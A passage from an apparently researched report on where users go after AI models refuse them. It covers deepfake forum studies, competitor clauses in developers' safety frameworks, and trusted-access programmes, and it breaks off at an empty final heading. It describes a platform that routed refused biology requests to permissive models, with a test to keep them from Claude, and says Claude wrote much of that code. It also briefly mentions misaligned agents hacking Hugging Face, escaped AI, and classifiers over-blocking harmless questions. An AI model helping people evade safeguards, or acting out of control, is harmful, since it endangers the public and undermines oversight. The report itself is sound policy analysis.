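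Switching was unusually easy for the boycotters. They could learn about an alternative from news coverage, and Claude had recently added a way to import memories from another assistant. People whose assistant refuses a harmful request usually get no such help, but they have a practical reason to move, whereas the boycotters' old assistant still worked. The figures therefore can't set an upper or lower limit on switching after a refusal. And since the boycotters were moving to a model with strict safeguards, their choices don't show where people with harmful aims would go.

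*Beyond Benchmarks*, a small survey, found that Grok attracted users who considered other platforms too restrictive. Some of those users might well leave if Grok became stricter about sexual images, for example. But the survey was about chat assistants in general and didn't follow users through a rule change.

### Deepfake forums after MrDeepfakes closed

The best evidence on harmful use comes from sexual deepfakes, which are fake explicit images or videos of real people made without their consent. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing them a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for these deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider.

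In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They name only 4chan, an anonymous forum, to avoid sending visitors to the other two. For each deepfake board, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornographic boards on the same site that had shown a similar trend in posts before the House vote. They treated the difference between the board and this mix as the combined effect of the law and the shutdown.

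| Site and board | What they counted | Average weekly difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
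| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

To get the p-values, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated each comparison board as if it were the affected one and checked how often it showed a break at least as large. With only ten boards in the 4chan test, the lowest possible p-value was 0.100, so that result is weaker than it looks from the size of the increase.

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Counting these requests comes much closer to measuring harm than counting app downloads does, although the study didn't measure how many people saw the images or what happened to the victims.

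Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that regulatory pressure mainly displaced activity to other sites. Their results are good evidence that the law and the shutdown didn't quickly reduce deepfakes on the sites they studied. The evidence that people moved to those sites from MrDeepfakes is weaker, because the researchers couldn't follow individual users between sites.

The increases also look too big to be mainly displacement. Earlier research had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, an average of about 134 a week over the site's seven years, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Website A also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors in the 23 weeks after the vote, compared with 1,880 contributors in MrDeepfakes' whole recorded history. The Website A figure can include the same person more than once, because someone who returned after two months without posting counted as newly active.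 MrDeepfakes may have been much busier than average in its last year, but it would have needed several times its average number of posts to explain the rise.

Better image generators are another possible explanation. They would increase posts on boards for AI-made images but have little effect on boards for ordinary pornography, which served as the comparison. The synthetic control can't adjust for a change that affects only the deepfake boards.

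Timing is also a problem. Posts on Website A began to diverge from the comparison in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote, so the shutdown in May could hardly have caused the initial change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content, and either is possible.

The lack of any visible fall matters more for judging the restriction than the exact cause of the rise. If people had given up when MrDeepfakes closed, other sites would have stayed level and the total would have fallen by whatever MrDeepfakes used to host. Other sites instead grew by much more than that, so the total almost certainly rose. The study can't rule out that it would have risen even faster without the law and the shutdown.

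The law was also very new. The President signed it on 19 May, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three sites were removing posts. So their study tested the announcement of the law more than its enforcement, and enforcement might have a larger effect.

### Earlier bans and closures

MrDeepfakes itself launched a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. The new site was built specifically for the banned material, so a list of substitutes made before the ban would not have included it.

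They also describe a study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith of two US laws against sex trafficking, known as FOSTA and SESTA. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed within two weeks of Congress passing the laws in 2018. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased significantly on foreign sites outside US jurisdiction. The researchers found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or on violence against women. Measuring violence is a big improvement on counting visitors, because it can show whether a restriction protected anyone even when nobody knows where all its users went. (Arrests are less useful, since they also depend on what the police choose to do.)

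Some studies of social media bans found less activity and less abusive language on the platform that imposed the ban. Others found that people moved to other platforms and stayed active there, often where they are harder to observe. Both findings can be true, because a platform can become more pleasant while the people it removed behave just as badly elsewhere.

Providers can find substitutes too. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators that people had long used to make sexual deepfakes, tightened its rules as the TAKE IT DOWN Act approached. When mainstream payment companies stopped serving it, it turned to cryptocurrency, so the payment restriction didn't necessarily make the site unavailable to its users.

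### Why threat reports miss most switching

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. These reports are a natural place to look for malicious users who combine several companies' models or switch to another company's model after a ban. They can contain good evidence of combining, because a company can see in its own records when a user pastes in another model's output, asks for prompts to use elsewhere, or mentions a second model by name.

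Movement after a ban is much harder to see. Suppose a company bans 100 accounts. Thirty of the people behind them go to a competitor, 20 start running an open-weight model on their own computers, 10 come back under a new name and 40 give up. The company may recognise some of the 10 who return, but the other 90 all stop sending requests, so it can't tell from its records whether 50 of them switched to another model or none did.

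The reports also start from the people a company caught. Someone who tries one request, gets a refusal and leaves for a more permissive model attracts little attention and is unlikely to appear in a report about banned accounts. Yet such people are central to estimating displacement. Careful criminals who split their work into harmless-looking parts may also be missing.

Files that Cisco Talos collected, rather than a company's threat report, revealed the hacker who met resistance from one model and moved to an uncensored one.

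## When a competitor's weaker safeguards change a developer's own rules

Some of developers' own safety rules depend on where users go after a model refuses their request, which developers can rarely see. Several safety frameworks let a developer consider competitors' models when deciding whether its own model is dangerous or how strict its safeguards must be. Under some of these rules, a developer could relax a safeguard because a competitor doesn't have one.

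### The argument for relaxing safeguards

The argument assumes that a competitor's model is as capable as the developer's own, that its safeguards are weaker, and that people who want harmful help can and will switch to it. If all three are true, the developer's stronger safeguards prevent little harm, and relaxing them would do little damage.

Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack. Half of those who ask the competitor's model succeed, compared with 2% of those who ask the developer's. If all 100 know about the competitor's model and can easily use it, 50 of them succeed no matter how strict the developer's safeguards are. If the developer relaxes its safeguards to the competitor's level, the total stays at 50, provided nobody gains from using both models.

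Strict safeguards also cost money and slow down releases. In an October 2025 analysis of these rules for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may worry about falling behind less careful competitors, although no company gave this reason in its framework. But a reputation for safety can win customers and staff, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their safeguards strict.

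The argument would sound strange in most industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they mention is research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories face much stricter regulation than AI developers do.

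### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most detailed conditions. OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires in one area, such as cybersecurity, if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. But it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

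Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but OpenAI would still have to meet all of these conditions.

By "severe harm", OpenAI means only disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the condition on overall risk even if the change led to many more ordinary break-ins or scams. (It has other safety measures for smaller harms, but this clause doesn't require it to count them.)

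Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about other companies' safeguards. The clause's conditions don't apply to this step, so a competitor's risky release could make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment or stay stricter than the competitor. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

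OpenAI has changed its practices a lot since April 2025, but apparently not this clause. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some training and would "evolve" the framework. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it declared that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Four weeks later, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

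OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes stricter requirements, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's own capabilities and access. But the post is not a new framework, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one by early December. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal requirements, that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 clause presumably still applies.

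### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made an exception only for an "extreme emergency". As Williams and colleagues recount, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and if AI would help defend against it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

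Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, set a much lower bar for weakening its safeguards, and version 2.2, from May 2025, kept it. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It could do so because it would then be adding only a small amount of risk. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

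*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't do the same. Under version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, it starts from a lower level and promises more only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting models from theft by a hostile state went from a company commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

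The new policy is firmer in one respect, because Anthropic now promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, such as classifiers and access controls, whatever competitors do. Under version 2.2 it could have lowered them. Anthropic's Board can still change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors.

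The current version is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must publish an ecosystem analysis if it finds that the industry-wide risk from AI systems like its own is high and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. The analysis has to cover

- how the capabilities and safeguards of its current and future models compare with those of competitors
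- how these comparisons affected its risk assessment
- any benefits of keeping its models available or developing more capable ones
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve Anthropic's risk reports. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report too. Anthropic doesn't define "major role", so a report could include a marginal-risk argument without needing approval from the Board and the Trust.

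More importantly, the required topics don't include what users would do. Anthropic could describe a competitor's weak safeguards in detail without estimating how many people would switch to the competitor's model, or testing whether people can do more with both models than with either alone. Without those results, nobody can tell how much risk Anthropic's model adds.

The policy also contains three commitments tied to competitors.

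| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
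| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI has automated research.

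None of these commitments requires a delay when a competitor is equally capable but careless. Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead in that case, and the second commitment applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred to competitors, explicitly or implicitly. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still allowed itself to lower the security around a model if that model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

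Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each release a model that would let the same group carry out the same attack. The group could use either model, so neither would meet the threshold if Meta applied it literally. Microsoft and Amazon also judge a model by what it adds beyond existing tools.

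OpenAI and Anthropic define some of their thresholds relative to a fixed point in the past, so a competitor's release can't make their models look harmless on these tests. OpenAI assesses help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, one example Anthropic gives of its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release can still affect how the companies respond to the danger.

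### Whether a company has used such a clause

No company appears to have publicly used one of these clauses. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment and doesn't seem to have announced one. It relied partly on a comparison with other open-weight models when it decided to release the gpt-oss models in 2025, but it didn't need an exception because it had also concluded that the models were below its High threshold.

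Anthropic's revised policy is partly a response to the possibility that one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the expected harm from known misalignment, where models behave in ways their developers didn't intend, is low. This claim is about absolute risk, so it requires no comparison with competitors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk is low.

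Outsiders could easily miss such a decision at other companies. If a developer places a new model below a danger threshold because of a competitor's model, it doesn't have to relax any safeguards, so there may be no change to announce. Companies also loosen safeguards for ordinary reasons. Anthropic made its biology classifier less strict in August 2026 because it was blocking too many harmless questions, and gave no sign that competitors had influenced the decision.

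The clearest public effect of competition so far has been on developers' own rules. Instead of invoking the exception in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer need an exception for the safeguards it didn't expect to achieve alone.

### Checking a competitor's model and safeguards

To use the argument, a developer has to show that the competitor's model is dangerous, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues find serious problems with showing each of these, and note that the companies don't explain how they would do it.

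A developer judging a competitor's capability risks overestimating it. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections although it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Competitors' public claims aren't reliable either, as CAISI found when it tested Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2.

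A shared measure of capability might help, and OpenAI has proposed basing common safety limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

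A developer may underestimate a competitor's safeguards. It can send harmful requests to the competitor's model and count the refusals, but this doesn't show how many accounts the competitor bans or what it does after a suspicious conversation. Companies keep some protections secret for commercial or security reasons. Two companies can also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues think developers lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. Managers under commercial pressure may also be too ready to believe that a competitor is careless.

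These checks are much easier for open-weight models. Anyone can download and test one, and since users can remove its safeguards, there is little need to measure their strength. But the best open-weight models have usually been several months behind the best closed ones, so the claim of equal capability tends to fail when a leading model first comes out.

The claim that a model's safeguards add little protection can become true later, once an open-weight model matches its abilities. When CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could plausibly have argued that its safeguards on Opus 4.6 no longer did much to stop skilled attackers with their own servers. It couldn't have argued this about its newest and most capable model. A clause that let developers relax safeguards only on older models, and only after independent tests of an open-weight equivalent,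 would therefore be easier to defend than the existing clauses.

### When matching a competitor adds risk

Even if the developer is right about the competitor, the total risk may rise, because some attackers may not know about the more permissive model or may find it hard to use. Williams and colleagues question the assumptions that attackers know about such models and can easily switch to them. They think switching is probably easy in most cases, but harder when moving from a closed model to an open-weight one. An attacker may also use a famous model instead of a more capable one they have never heard of.

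Suppose 20 of the 100 people in the earlier example know only the developer's model. Before any change, 40 of the other 80 succeed with the competitor's model, and on average 0.4 of the 20 succeed with the developer's. The table shows how the total of 40.4 changes when the developer relaxes its safeguards.

| What changes | Expected successes | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 | None |
| The developer stays slightly stricter than the competitor, so 40% of the 20 succeed | 48 | 19% |
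| The developer matches the competitor, so 50% of the 20 succeed | 50 | 24% |
| The developer matches the competitor, and the 80 who know both models succeed 60% of the time by combining them | 58 | 44% |

OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the competitor makes only a small difference here. The larger problem is that a fifth of the attackers weren't using the competitor's model, and the developer's old safeguards were stopping almost all of them.

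The last row assumes that the two models complement each other. Since that varies from pair to pair, a developer would have to test its own model together with the competitor's.

The argument also doesn't work for accidents, which increase with the number of people exposed, or for cases where an AI system escapes its developer's control. Williams and colleagues give the example of one model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model could double the chance, and five would bring it to 4.9% if the risks were independent. Several escaped models might also exchange code or make one another's behaviour worse, which would raise the total.

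This matters for OpenAI because its clause covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking. Users switching between models has very little effect on whether a company loses control of an AI that is improving itself. OpenAI would still have to judge that the overall risk didn't meaningfully increase, and it's hard to see how a competitor's carelessness could support that conclusion for self-improvement.

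### Two ways that standards could fall

Williams and colleagues describe two ways risk can rise across companies. In a sudden "race to the bottom," one company weakens its safeguards and others quickly follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. In a slower "boiling frog" process, each company makes a change that adds only a little risk, and nobody notices the total rising.

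The slow version repeats the problem of a moving baseline, but now companies weaken existing safeguards as well as release new models. Anthropic's old clause used the word "small" and OpenAI uses "meaningfully", but neither company attaches a number to its term.

OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the competitor is meant to prevent a race to weaken safeguards. If two companies had the same rule and could measure each other's safeguards accurately, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, because the rule wouldn't let the less strict one relax its safeguards. But if each overlooks some of the other's protections, both can keep relaxing their safeguards while believing they are the stricter one. Suppose both let through 2% of harmful requests, and each estimates the other's rate at twice its true value. The first company believes the second lets through 4%, so it relaxes its own safeguards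 until they let through 3%. The second then estimates the first's rate at 6% and moves to 5%. The first now estimates the second's rate at 10% and moves to 9%.

Accurate measurements wouldn't help if a third company had no such rule. Whenever that company weakened its safeguards, the others could follow, always staying a little stricter. Cornell professor Sarah Kreps raised a similar concern shortly before Anthropic went public, asking in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* whether competition from Chinese models that "likely will tell you whatever you want" would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails.

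OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence that competition does not automatically lead developers to weaken their safeguards. In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCom reports that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

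However, most of these measures were meant to stop OpenAI's own systems from misbehaving. They followed a July incident in which misaligned AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. If OpenAI prevents its agents from hacking someone, that harm doesn't move to another company's model. Competition more easily weakens the case for safeguards against misuse, because users who are refused can go elsewhere, and OpenAI's pause doesn't show how it would respond to that.

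Williams and colleagues also question whether "it would have happened anyway" is a good excuse. They describe a worker who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without working in that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner responsible. A developer that adopted a safeguard and later dropped it might have an even weaker defense, because it could hardly claim not to have foreseen the risk.

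### The case against acting alone

Anthropic's main reply is that the total risk depends on all developers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it argues that if a careful company paused development to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development moves. Anthropic also argues that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

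Unlike the argument about users switching, this one concerns whether to keep developing powerful models at all, and it could be true even if very few refused users moved to a competitor. It depends on whether having Anthropic among the leading companies makes the others safer. Anthropic (2026) offers some evidence in its announcement of version 3.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies later built classifiers against biological weapons. Those companies might have done so anyway, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in concluding that the world is better off if it keeps developing powerful models.

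Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He points out that exceptions of this kind were part of the idea of responsible scaling policies from the start, when he helped METR develop it in 2023. METR suggested that a company might continue if other developers' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the company had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

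Karnofsky now thinks this plan relied too much on clear evidence of danger. He describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped work in this grey zone would probably look alarmist, and that competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

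Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had passed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so employees felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want the pressure to continue. This is a good argument against automatic pauses, but it also applies to competitor clauses. If a company can go ahead only by showing that its marginal risk is small, its employees will feel pressure to find that it is.

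Another option was to keep the old commitments and invoke the exception when necessary. Karnofsky expects this would have caused little public alarm and taught other companies to drop safety commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy openly and in advance. He also doubts that any leading company would pause for long on its own, regardless of its policy.

Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic's commitments tied to competitors are a signal of its intentions and don't solve the coordination problem, because it is very hard to know how capable competitors' unreleased models are or how well competitors guard against risks. But if this uncertainty prevents Anthropic from promising to match competitors' safeguards, the same uncertainty means it can't rely on those safeguards being weaker. The ecosystem analysis is therefore most useful when it covers open-weight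 models or competitors that let outsiders test their safeguards.

Some critics object more to the broken expectations than to the new rules. A commenter on Karnofsky's post reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and regards the change as a broken promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people that impression. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that in October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a broader set of criticisms from Nathan Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying Mythos and strictly filtering biology requests. Those choices suggest that the company will sometimes accept losses for safety, but they don't replace a commitment about what it will do when the losses are much larger.

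### GovAI's mixed view of version 3.0

Williams and Freund, who had also worked on GovAI's critical analysis of competitor clauses, at first disliked version 3.0. They feared that dropping the pause commitment would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible warning, and they don't expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies a release.

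After a closer look, Williams and Freund became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they agree that no company can solve the problem alone. They also share Karnofsky's concern that the old exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think admitting these limits is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They welcome the new risk reports, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. They also welcome the commitment to match better protections at other companies, which could encourage companies to compete to improve their protections.

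Williams and Freund's remaining objections are mostly about who checks Anthropic's work. The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from public reports. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a lot of important information, though since version 3.2 the Trust can also request one. Williams and Freund suggest promises that wouldn't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing or spending for safety goals, or Board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. They also think that if Anthropic believes only collective action can keep the risk low, it should push harder for regulation.

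Some people worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Karnofsky hopes that companies will adopt both, and that public comparison of the reports will put pressure on companies that write poor ones. That comparison would be much more informative if the reports all included the same tests of competitors' models and the same estimates of where users go after a model refuses them.

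## What companies and governments do to limit switching

When a model refuses a request, the user may be a security professional doing routine work or someone planning an attack. Either can switch to another model, but few measures to limit switching affect both.

### Fewer blocks for verified users

In a trusted access programme, a developer checks who users are and gives those it approves a model that blocks fewer requests. A hospital's security team needs this kind of access because testing its own network looks much like attacking it. If Claude refuses to help, the team might use GLM-5.3 instead.

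These programmes mainly let a developer keep its public model strict and refuse strangers without losing as many professional customers. They do nothing to stop an attacker from switching to another model.

Anthropic's programme for security work has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
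| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

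The tiers differ greatly in what they let the model do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten multistage hacking challenges five times each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34, or 68%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on the same benchmark without safeguards, so Red Team Access seems to remove nearly all the protection this test can detect.

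The 46 blocked attempts were at attack challenges, which Defense Access isn't meant to allow, so they don't show that the tier fails defenders. Testing defenders' everyday tasks would better show whether they have a reason to switch. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many verified users still take blocked work to another company's model.

Some evidence suggests that access is useful. Partners in Project Glasswing, an earlier programme that Anthropic has merged into this one, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. But that figure doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners would have found with GLM-5.2 or another company's model.

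Biologists had to wait longer. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. That month, it was limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it worked on an access programme with the US government. So for much of the summer, a biologist who wanted the best available model had a good reason to look at other companies' products. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers vetted researchers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

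OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI then added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. Individual members must pass a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, and that anyone who doesn't goes back to standard access.

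For biology, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can considerably hinder some researchers with beneficial aims.

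### Who can't get in

Anthropic's cyber programme excludes everyone on the free plan. A freelance penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission, can't apply as an individual for the tier that covers this work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. An approved firm still needs separate permission to use Claude for client work, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts to the model.

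Each of these rules has an obvious security purpose. Together they exclude many people who are skilled enough to run an open-weight model and have paid work that requires one. They are probably the honest users most likely to switch, and the programme gives them the least help. (Someone Anthropic turns down can also try OpenAI.)

People in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service can't legitimately use the programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues more broadly that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Defenders without access may face attackers using an open-weight model with no safeguards.

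### How attackers can get verified access

A trusted access programme checks a person or an organisation, but an attacker can take over an approved account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole AI API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

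Nothing suggests that this key came with verified access, but the case shows why the programme requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, a thief could use a stolen key for a week at most before having to steal another. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Anthropic also monitors for misuse, and requires members of the programme to let it store their data for this purpose. But organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with zero data retention, which means that Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. Companies with confidential data have good reasons to want this, but it makes misuse much harder to spot when it is spread over many harmless-looking sessions.

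*Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for OpenAI's enterprise programme, says that OpenAI doesn't expect its vetting checks to prevent all misuse and that they work together with its other safeguards.

### A platform built to switch models

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report contains the clearest documented case of refused requests going to a competitor. In May, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform hid its users' location by sending traffic through the United States, and hid what they wrote by using a zero-data-retention service.

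The platform's developer noticed that Claude's refusals annoyed customers and built a feature that sent refused requests to another company's model. It worked like the fallback in Fable 5, except that requests went to a model that would answer instead of one that could do less harm.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developer had changed the platform to send biology requests straight to more permissive models and written a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

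These scientists needed no effort or knowledge to switch, because the platform did it automatically. That weakens one of the better reasons to expect incomplete displacement, that people don't know about the alternatives or can't be bothered to try them. Anthropic chose this single case because it was notable, so it can't be used to estimate a switching share. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

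In a second case, a researcher who was also in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about dangerous influenza viruses. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked that kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic could accept this outcome because it judged that the two models gave mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have given.

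In the net-effect formula, q was well below r, so even complete switching would have reduced the harm. However, Anthropic could see only what the researcher did with Claude. If they were also asking another company's model for the harder parts, q was higher than it looked.

Two further cases in the report, about toxins, persuaded Anthropic that classifiers alone are not enough. The researchers described their work mostly as medical, and the classifier let nearly all of it through, as designed. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells access to those programmes, but the argument is reasonable. A drug company and a weapons laboratory can ask the same technical question, and the text alone may not show which of them is asking.

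### What competing companies tell each other

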